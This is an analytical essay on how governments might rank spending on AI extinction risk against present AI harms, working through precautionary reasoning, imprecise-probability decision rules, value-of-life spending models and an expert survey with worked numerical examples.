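The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable", so governments can have more or less of it, and notes that prioritising some risks involves trade-offs. Randall's template suggests making the response proportionate, with more serious threats and stronger evidence justifying stronger remedies. This can rank two risks if one is both more serious and better supported by evidence. But extinction is more serious than data breaches, while the evidence for data breaches is much stronger, so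 the template does not show which should come first. Randall also defines a threat partly by its likelihood, so applying the full template requires some estimate of probability.

Steel's version comes closer to setting how much precaution to take without a probability. A government chooses a level of safety, then adopts the cheapest consistent measures that achieve it. This works well for a chemical if toxicologists can say what exposure is safe. They often divide a dose that was acceptable in animal tests by 100 to allow for uncertainty. AI researchers have no comparable figure to start from. Even if they did, a ministry that could not afford to meet its safety targets for both extinction and fraud would still have to choose between them.

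Proportionality is more helpful in choosing among measures against a single danger. Randall favours remedies that also produce evidence about the threat, and would use them on weaker evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has extra value if we expect to learn more later. For example, a country can postpone cutting down a rainforest but can hardly restore it afterwards. The same reasoning could lead a government to delay an AI model temporarily rather than allow a release it could not undo. None of this shows whether another million dollars should go to testing advanced models or to helping victims of deepfakes.

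To make that comparison, the ministry has to decide how far greater severity makes up for weaker evidence. Suppose it values the damage from a disputed catastrophe at $500 billion and from a well-documented harm at $1 billion. If it counts only one-hundredth of the disputed damage because the evidence is weak, the catastrophe comes to $5 billion and looks like the larger problem. If it counts one-thousandth, the catastrophe comes to $500 million and looks like the smaller one. The ministry would get the same results by giving the catastrophe a probability of 1% or 0.1%.

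A legislature could set such a weight by vote and defend it as a political choice about how cautious to be, which would be more honest than presenting it as a scientific estimate. But the precautionary principle does not determine what the weight should be, and people who reject a 1% probability of catastrophe are likely to reject a weight of one-hundredth too.

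## Why a wide range of probabilities gives no ranking

A ministry that doesn't want to defend a single probability of extinction could use the whole range of estimates instead. The range is enough to rank two programmes if one is better than the other at every probability in it. Whether this is the case depends on the programmes as well as the probabilities.

### Two programmes

The following example is invented. A ministry has money for one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A repairs faulty AI software in hospitals and prevents 200 deaths. Programme B pays for research on controlling advanced AI, which slightly reduces the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. If p is the probability of extinction and r is the fraction of that risk that the research removes, the expected number of lives B saves is:

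p × r × 8 billion

Suppose that estimates of p run from 0.01% to 12%. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a figure of 12% or higher. Nobody has measured r for research of this kind, so suppose the ministry's advisers put it between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The table shows the expected number of lives B would save. Its middle rows use the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%).

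| Probability of extinction (p) | r = 1 in 1,000,000 | r = 1 in 100,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.38% | 30 | 304 | 3,040 |
| 3% | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 12% | 960 | 9,600 | 96,000 |

B saves from 0.8 to 96,000 lives, and A's 200 falls inside that range. B does better than A in eight of the twelve cells, but that count is not evidence that B is better, because A would do better in most cells if the table had enough extra rows near 0.01%.

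The *break-even probability* is the value of p at which the two programmes have equal expected value:

p = 200 / (r × 8 billion)

The break-even probability is 0.025% at the highest r and 2.5% at the lowest. Whatever the advisers think about r, B is better if p is above 2.5%, and A is better if p is below 0.025%. Between those values, the answer depends on r. A ministry that trusted the AI experts' median of 3% would therefore rank B first, though 3% is only just above the threshold. One that trusted the superforecasters' 0.38% would have no ranking.

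Uncertainty about r matters as much as uncertainty about p, because a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. The estimate of lives saved by B would still range from 80 to 8,000 if everyone agreed that p was 1%, and from 8 to 9,600 if everyone agreed that r was one in 100,000. Most of the public argument is about p, but settling it might leave the ministry no closer to a decision. Forecasters in tournaments estimate how likely extinction is, but not how much of the risk a particular research grant would remove.

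The lack of a ranking is also specific to these two programmes. If A prevented 100,000 deaths, it would be better than B at every value in the range. If A cost the same but had only a 50% chance of preventing a single death, B would be better at every value. Work on extinction can therefore sometimes be ranked against work on present harms even when the probability of extinction is unresolved.

### Requiring agreement across the range

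Almost all decision theorists accept *dominance*, the principle that one option is preferable to another if it is at least as good whatever turns out to be true and better in some cases. Dominance doesn't help the ministry choose between A and B, because A is better at some values of p and r, and B is better at others. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), choosing between options that no other option dominates is the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty.

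*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) extends dominance to sets of probabilities. A person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in the set. If one option has the higher expected value under some distributions and the lower under others, the two are incomparable, as A and B are here.

Incomparable options are not equally good. If A and B were equally good, increasing the number of deaths A prevents from 200 to 201 would make A the better choice. But 201 also lies between 0.8 and 96,000, so the improved A is still incomparable with B. The ministry therefore can't conclude that the two programmes deserve equal budgets.

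Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep their existing plans unless they prefer an alternative. A ministry already running either the hospital programme or the research programme would therefore continue it. Inertia protects people from a *money pump*, in which someone pays a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up where they started with less money. Someone who swaps only for an option they prefer will never complete this cycle.

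However, Bewley says that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. He introduced it partly to explain why investors turn down opportunities they find hard to evaluate. A government that used inertia to guide public spending would favour whichever programme it happened to start first.

Other rules permit some options and exclude others without ranking them. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. *Maximality* permits any option unless some single alternative is better under every probability. *E-admissibility* is stricter and permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability. Both rules permit either A or B.

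The two rules can give different verdicts on a compromise. Suppose the ministry splits its money equally and gets half the benefit of each programme, but loses five lives' worth of benefit to the cost of running both. The split is never the best option, because A is better below the break-even point and B is better above it. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, but maximality permits it because neither A nor B is better than the split across the whole range. In a thesis that discusses both kinds of rule and their use in climate policy, Bradley describes the conclusions as largely negative, since deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

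### Rules that turn the range into a score

A ministry that wants a definite answer can use one of several rules that reduce each programme's range to a single number, but the ranking of A and B depends on which rule it uses.

The maximin or worst-case rule, which Sunstein applies to regulation, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). If the ministry looks only at final outcomes, the two programmes tie under this rule, because extinction remains possible under both and is the worst outcome. B removes at most one ten-thousandth of the risk, but the programmes would still tie if it removed 99%.

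Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, apply the worst-case idea to probabilities instead. Their rule finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities in the set, then picks the option for which this value is highest. A's lowest expected value is 200 lives and B's is 0.8, so the rule picks A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose as if following the rule. One condition is *uncertainty aversion*: if a person likes two gambles equally, they like a mixture of the two at least as much, because a mixture can hedge against being wrong. The proof does not show that a government ought to be averse to uncertainty.

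The answer also depends on what the ministry counts. Suppose it counts the total number of people it expects AI to kill, not the number each programme saves. The worst case for both programmes is now a p of 12%, when the expected death toll from extinction is 960 million. A lowers the toll by 200, while B lowers it by 960 even at the lowest r. Under the same rule, the ministry then picks B. This method is arguably closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which evaluates an act by its outcomes in each possible state of the world, not by its difference from doing nothing. Officials who already preferred one programme could justify it by choosing the scoring method that favours it.

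*Minimax regret*, which comes from Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, avoids this problem because it compares the programmes with each other at the same values of p and r. The regret of an option is the difference between its value and that of the best option available in the same circumstances. The rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest:

- If the ministry chooses A, its greatest regret is 96,000 − 200 = 95,800 lives.
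- If the ministry chooses B, its greatest regret is 200 − 0.8 = 199.2 lives.

Under the rule, the ministry would choose B by a wide margin. If it could divide its money, and benefits rose in proportion to spending, it would give B about 99.8% of the budget.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a medical version of the same problem. A doctor must choose between monitoring a patient and operating, knowing only a range for the probability that the patient is ill. If surgery removes the disease completely, the doctor minimises the maximum regret by operating when the midpoint of the range exceeds the break-even probability. If the range runs from 5% to 50% and the break-even probability is 20%, the midpoint is 27.5%, so the doctor should operate.

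The midpoint of the ministry's range for p is about 6%. This is above 2.5%, the break-even probability at the lowest r, so minimax regret picks B even on the most pessimistic view of the research. But the midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so adding one adviser with an extreme view could move it a long way, even if hundreds of other estimates stayed the same.

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, which gives a weight α to the best case and 1 − α to the worst. Measured in lives saved, B scores higher than A when:

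α × 96,000 + (1 − α) × 0.8 > 200

This is true if α is more than about 0.2%. Someone who gave the worst case 99% of the weight would still choose B.

Finally, the ministry could average over the range, using the Bayesian method described in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would assign a single subjective probability distribution to all the possibilities and choose the option with the highest average. If every value of p in the range is equally likely, and so is every value of r, B saves about 24,000 lives on average. If each tenfold step down from the maximum is equally likely instead, so that p and r are as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% of their maximum as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 2,900. Both averages favour B. Averaging would favour A only if the ministry put nearly all the probability near the bottom of the range.

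The table gives each programme's score, measured in lives saved except where it says otherwise.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across the whole range | 200 | 0.8 to 96,000 | None |
| Worst final outcome | Extinction | Extinction | Tie |
| Highest minimum expected value | 200 | 0.8 | A |
| Smallest maximum regret (lives forgone) | 95,800 | 199.2 | B |
| Mix with 1% of the weight on the best case | 200 | 961 | B |
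| Average, all values of p and r equally likely | 200 | About 24,000 | B |

Three rules favour B and one favours A, but this count does not settle the ranking, because the last three rules are not independent: they all give B credit for its very large best case. There is also no neutral way to choose among the rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a remark describing as "rare and uninteresting" the cases in which one decision rule is best whatever the truth turns out to be.

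### An obstacle for both sides

B is better than A if p × r is more than one in 40 million, and worse if it is less. People who want to put extinction first and people who want to put present harms first therefore both need to know p × r, which is unknown, so neither side can win by pointing out that the other cannot establish it.

Someone who prefers A because its benefits are certain is comparing the fewest lives each programme might save. If governments applied that rule generally, they would fund very little basic medical research, since the lowest plausible benefit of most projects is close to zero. Someone who prefers B because so much is at stake is relying on averaging or regret, and would have to accept other projects with tiny chances of enormous benefits. Both can defend their rule, but neither can claim that the evidence requires their ranking.

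The example has also favoured A by treating its benefit as exactly 200 lives. Estimates of how much a programme reduces a present harm are often very uncertain too. If A might prevent anywhere from 20 to 2,000 deaths, the break-even probability runs from 0.0025% to 25%, depending on A's benefit and on r. The whole disputed range for p, from 0.01% to 12%, lies inside those limits, so agreeing on a value of p within it would not be enough to rank the programmes. Better evidence about hospital software would help to rank them as much as better evidence about extinction would.

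### Whether a rational person must have one probability

Many statisticians and economists would say that the ministry has created its own difficulty. In the Bayesian view, a rational person has a single probability for every event, however little evidence they have. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls minimax rules "ill-founded", although he had proposed minimax regret two decades earlier. He argues that studying which decisions are defensible leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

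In practice, this means doing the calculation with the best numbers available. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves considered this "run the numbers" response to deep uncertainty and allowed that it might be correct in the end. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls it naive.

One argument for the Bayesian view is that people without a single probability may refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone thinks the probability of an event lies between 10% and 90%, and is offered two bets. The first wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The second has the same stakes with the outcomes reversed. Each bet is unfavorable at some probabilities in the range, so a rule that requires taking a bet only if it is favorable at all of them permits the person to refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

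The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible decision theory works with sets of probabilities, a challenge that *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer. Chandler replies that Elga's standard is too strict, and that at least one kind of imprecise theory meets a slightly weaker one. Taking both of the two bets is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so anyone who knows that both will be offered has a good reason to accept them. The difficulty is greatest for people who decide on each bet as it is offered and forget the ones they have refused.

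Daniel Ellsberg made the best-known case against the Bayesian view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes choices in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had assigned any probabilities to the outcomes. In his most famous example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random and wins $100 if the bet is correct.

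1. Offered a bet on red or a bet on black, most people choose red.
2. Offered a bet on "red or yellow" or a bet on "black or yellow", most people choose "black or yellow".

If these people had a single set of probabilities, their first choice would mean they thought red more likely than black. Yellow wins under both bets in the second choice, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Their second choice would therefore mean they thought black more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. A simpler explanation is that people prefer bets with known chances, which are exactly one-third for red and two-thirds for "black or yellow".

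Ellsberg put his examples to many of the leading decision theorists. Some chose as Savage's theory requires. Others broke its rules and felt guilty, and some broke them and stood by their choices after thinking them over. Savage was in this last group when Ellsberg tested him. This matters because Savage defended his axioms as rules that a sensible person would want to follow on reflection, not as a description of how people behave.

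The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied by imagining that a coin toss decides which of the two choices counts. Someone who bets on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the colour of the ball. Someone who bets on black for heads and "red or yellow" for tails has the same chance. It seems odd, then, to have a firm preference in each of the separate choices. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem because it removes the ambiguity that people were trying to avoid.

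Ellsberg also proposed a rule for such cases, which mixes a person's best estimate with the worst case according to how much they trust the estimate. Suppose the ministry's best estimates are a p of 0.38% and an r of one in 100,000, so that B saves 304 lives. If ρ is the ministry's confidence in that figure, B's score is:

ρ × 304 + (1 − ρ) × 0.8

This is more than 200 only if ρ is above about 66%. So two officials with the same best estimates could disagree about the programmes if one trusts the estimates more.

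Later theorists showed that people can choose in an orderly way without a single probability. Bewley dropped the assumption that people can compare every pair of options, and Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened one of the standard conditions on preferences. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two approaches. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. A choice is subjectively rational if its lowest expected value across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If the ministry counts lives saved, neither choice is objectively rational, but choosing A is subjectively rational.

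A probability of 50% can also rest on good evidence or on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Bayesians can represent the difference in evidence by pointing out that new evidence would change the second figure more easily, but this gives them no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin. Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* adds that thinking harder cannot make up for missing information.

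Even if every official ought to have a single probability, the ministry might not have one. In the example, someone who thinks p is 0.01% should choose A, and someone who thinks it is 12% should choose B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that if members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them will always respect the preferences they all share. The group can guarantee respect for those preferences only by adopting one member's views. The Bayesian argument may therefore work for a person deciding alone but not for a government that has to justify its budget to people who disagree.

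A more practical criticism is that using a range means treating every probability in it alike. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that anyone who can separate plausible probabilities from implausible ones can probably make finer distinctions too. For example, a ministry might consider 12% plausible but 1% much more plausible.

Dominitz and Manski offer a way to express such judgements without probabilities. A decision maker gives each possibility a *degree of membership* from 0 to 1 and multiplies the regret by that number. The degrees need not add up to 1. If the lowest values of p and r have a degree of 1, a decision maker using this method chooses B as long as the highest values have a degree above about 0.002. But people who disagree about p will probably disagree about degrees of membership too. The list of possibilities may also be incomplete, as Carpenter,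 Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025). Dominitz and Manski allow for a catch-all "none of the above", but a decision maker then has to set limits on how good or bad it could be.

### Counting future generations

The example has so far counted only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 8 trillion present and future lives are at stake, a thousand times the present population. B then saves between 800 and 96 million lives. Even the lowest value is above 200, so B is better than A across the whole range and under every rule in the table except the one based only on the worst outcome. The same is true whenever more than 2 trillion lives are at stake, which is about 15,000 years of births at the present rate.

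Counting future people can therefore produce a ranking without settling p or r, but it requires other disputed assumptions. Some think that preventing a person from coming into existence harms nobody, which returns the total to the 8 billion people alive today. Others would give future lives less weight. If the ministry gave each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one, B would be worth between about 1.6 and 192,000 lives, and there would again be no ranking.

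The number of future lives also depends on how long humanity would survive if AI did not destroy it. If other dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. At 130 million births a year, this would add 130 billion people. B would then save between 14 and 1.7 million lives, and A's 200 would again fall within the range. The case for B based on future generations is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that humanity is in great danger now but will be very safe later.

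Many people are also suspicious of how this argument works. At the bottom of the range, B lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion. No experiment could detect such a change. If p or r turned out to be a thousand times smaller, supporters of B could restore its lead by assuming a thousand times as many future people, so evidence about the programme would stop mattering. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far *fanaticism*, and Pascal's mugging shows why it is troubling. Price's reply that AI risk is far from tiny doesn't fully answer this concern. It may be true of p, but the ministry is paying for the reduction, p × r, which is still tiny.

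A ministry that ignores any change in probability smaller than, say, one in a million could reject research programmes that would together eliminate the risk. Suppose p is 0.5% and each of 10,000 programmes would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. Each programme would lower the probability of extinction by one in 2 million, so the ministry would reject them all. A regulator who considers AI releases one at a time has the same problem. People who find fanaticism unacceptable still need a way to distinguish a small contribution to a worthwhile effort from a speculative bet on an enormous benefit.

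The argument from future generations also assumes that B cannot make things worse. Research on controlling AI might speed up the development of dangerous systems or give developers false confidence. If r could be as low as minus one in a million, B's effect with 8 trillion lives at stake would range from 960,000 lives lost to 96 million saved. Counting more future people would then widen the range in both directions without ever producing a ranking.

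The same difficulty applies to A. Repairing hospital software might strengthen public institutions, or it might encourage hospitals to rely on AI that later fails. With 8 trillion lives at stake, a change of one in 40 billion in the probability of extinction would matter as much as the 200 deaths that A prevents. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that if they take uncertainty about such indirect effects seriously and follow the maximality rule, they cannot justify preferring a charity that prevents malaria deaths to one that grants wishes to sick children. Critics find this conclusion so implausible that they think one of the argument's premises must be wrong. Mogensen is also inclined to reject the conclusion, but he does not think we have a compelling decision theory that supports the usual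 rankings and takes both the distant future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

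## The reply that rough estimates are enough

Someone can accept that estimates of extinction risk differ enormously and still argue that officials can rank priorities. On this view, officials only need to be confident that the probability of extinction is above the break-even probability, even if they don't know its exact value.

Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". Their most convincing example is pandemics. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the chance in any year can be put at about 1% without forecasting an unprecedented event. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth about $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic programmes they recommend would cost.

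AI has no such record, so the reply works only if the break-even risk is low enough that even very rough estimates exceed it. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, argues that it is, because governments already value lives so highly. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the exact amount to spend, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He thinks even a 1% risk would justify economically large measures.

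### The value of a statistical life

Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is then $10 million, though this is not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

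Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

This gives officials a common scale for some of the comparisons they need to make. Research on controlling advanced AI and repairs to faulty hospital software both prevent deaths, so officials can value both in dollars. The scale does not cover harms such as wrongful arrests.

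It is also less reliable for large risks. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. People who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may be unwilling or unable to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk.

### Jones's model

Jones starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity while trying to limit those deaths. He argues that if the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison also doesn't establish how large the AI risk is, because there is no equivalent of the death counts people could follow in 2020.

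In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of one period, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is spending on safety divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

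Jones then enters figures that he regards as low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180.

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On this calculation, the country should spend at least 1.8% of GDP. Jones offers the 0.01 as plausible, without measuring it.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody acts. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The value of life falls to about 122 years of consumption, because the average person will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because the model discounts the future slightly.

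The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the optimum falls to 8.3%. When Jones changes the other assumptions one at a time, the optimum ranges from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also give some weight to a future generation as large as the present one.

Since these inputs are all uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew each one at random from a range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. The runs with zero spending mostly combined a low risk with ineffective remedies.

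The 8.1% average depends on Jones's assumption that the risk is between 0% and 2%, with every value equally likely. When he raised the upper limit to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The simulations show what follows if the risk is within a chosen range, but they don't provide evidence that the risk falls within that range.

### Putting forecasts into the model

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides risks to test the model with. With Jones's other baseline values, the optimal share s solves this equation:

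e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × risk × 122 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 is the effectiveness of ten years of spending (10 × ln 2), and the 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending can remove. When s is zero, the left side equals 1. As s rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so the two can be equal at a positive s only if the right side starts above 1. This requires a ten-year risk above 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24%. Below that, the model's optimal spending is zero.

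The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly. The AI experts' median was 3%, or about 0.4% a decade.

| Risk over ten years | Source of the figure | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Top of the simulated range | 23.2% |
| 1% | Baseline | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | Half the baseline | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | AI experts' median | 5.9% |
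| 0.24% | Break-even point | 0% |
| 0.05% | Superforecasters' median | 0% |

The two medians fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. A government that trusts the AI experts would spend nearly 6% of GDP, and one that trusts the superforecasters would spend nothing. In the simulations, 97.5% of runs used a risk above the superforecasters' figure.

Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification. The AI experts' median estimate was 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. In the model, the risk before 2030 is far too low to justify any spending, but the risk over the following two decades, about 0.5% per decade, would justify spending more than 8% of GDP. A government might still need to start spending early, but the model has only one period, so it can't be used to work out when.

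Forecasts already account for some safety work, but the model starts from the risk if nobody does any, so the figure entered in the model should be higher than the forecast. This correction would raise the superforecasters' 0.05% to the break-even point only if safety work were removing about four-fifths of the risk, and in the baseline it can never remove more than half. If safety work removes half the risk, the AI experts' 0.4% doubles to 0.8%, which raises optimal spending to about 13%.

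The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. It rises to 0.47% if a life is worth $5 million, and to 0.59% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Either change would make optimal spending zero at the AI experts' median estimate. But if spending could remove all of the risk, and a single year's GDP would remove 99% of it, even the superforecasters' median estimate would justify spending about 2% of GDP. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so a rough estimate of the risk is not enough by itself.

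### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The model's recommendations also look too expensive by its own standards. Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs the average American about $88,000 and lowers their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the ten years of spending that reduce the risk as one period, but it counts the 180 years of consumption that a life is worth as 180 periods. At ten years per period, 180 years is only 18 periods.

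Correcting this has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten. The break-even ten-year risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, so the baseline risk of 1% no longer justifies any spending, and neither does the AI experts' median. Spending 15.8% of GDP would require a ten-year risk of 10%.

The simpler calculation holds up better. Spread over ten years, the 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. Replacing the 1% risk with the superforecasters' 0.05% reduces the yearly share to 0.009%, or nearly $3 billion. Shulman and Thornley estimate that under $100 million a year is spent on preventing an AI catastrophe, based partly on an estimate for 2020. Even if the true figure is now several times higher, both calculations support spending more.

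The two versions of the model give different results for the superforecasters' estimate because they make different assumptions about the first dollars spent. With a fixed effectiveness of 0.01, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion. In the full model, the first million achieves hardly more than each of the millions that follow it. If a neglected field has some cheap and useful projects, the full model does not account for them. This possibility makes a modest increase in spending easier to defend than a programme costing several per cent of GDP, but the case for the increase relies on an effectiveness that Jones has only guessed.

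Neither version ranks extinction against present harms, because Jones compares safety spending only with ordinary consumption. The same comparison could also justify a programme against deepfake fraud.

### The cost–benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley start with programmes that governments could fund, such as early detection of new diseases, safer laboratories, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They count only deaths among Americans, and find that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Their case therefore avoids disputes over the value of future generations. They think this matters in a democracy, because voters would not accept extreme sacrifices for people who may never exist.

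They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For its probability over the next century, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% a decade. They then compare costs and benefits:

1. The programmes would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
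2. They would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so this saves an average of 181,500 American lives (0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million).
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

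These steps do not use the level of risk, which matters only because a reduction of 0.1 percentage points has to be plausible. To defend that figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, which they call a low bar. Their best estimate is five in a thousand, but both figures are judgments about the effect of programmes that nobody has tested against such an event.

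Replacing Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk with the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers the total risk to about 8% a century, or 0.85% a decade. The programmes break even if they lower the risk per decade by 0.062 percentage points, which is about 3% of the original risk or 7% of the reduced one. It is reasonable to think that $400 billion could achieve either reduction, so the case for spending more on preventing catastrophes still holds.

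The position of AI within that case does not. With Ord's figures, AI is the largest of the three risks, twice as likely as nuclear war. With 0.38%, it is the smallest, about an eighth as likely as an engineered pandemic. (Replacing one estimate and keeping the other two is not quite fair, since someone who trusts the superforecasters on AI should consult them on pandemics and nuclear war as well.)

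Work on AI might still be worth funding. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost up to $10 billion, a small part of the total. On their cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points. To do that, it would have to remove about 0.15% of the AI risk on Ord's estimate, or about 3% on the superforecasters' estimate. Someone could easily believe that $10 billion would remove 0.15% of the risk but doubt that it would remove 3%.

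Comparing the package with work on present harms is harder than showing that it passes a cost–benefit test. Before discounting, the package saves a life for about $2.2 million if it lowers the risk by 0.1 points, or for about $440,000 if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. Suppose repairs to hospital software save lives for $1 million each. All three costs are well below $7 million, so a government with enough money should fund both programmes. If it can afford only one, it should choose the repairs if the package would lower the risk by 0.1 points, but the package if the reduction would be 0.5 points.

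### Asking experts to rank the risks

Another way to use rough judgments is to ask many experts about all the risks at once. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

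The 24 risks included both present harms, such as discrimination and fraud, and dangers from more advanced systems. For each one, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each. These were the five highest average scores if current practice continues:

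| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The experts therefore placed present and future dangers on one numerical scale, contrary to the weak conclusion that this cannot be done. But the top five scores differ by only 0.05 points, and the intervals for catastrophic harm all overlap, so the order within this group means very little.

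The order also depended on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The difference may be partly because experts considered every risk when answering this question, including those outside their expertise.

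Averaging the severity levels creates a more basic problem. Level 2 means injuries but no deaths, level 3 means up to 99 deaths, and level 5 means more than a million. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 scores 3.0, while a risk with a 20% chance of level 5 and an 80% chance of level 2 scores 2.6. The first therefore ranks higher, even though it kills fewer than 100 people and the second kills more than 200,000 on average.

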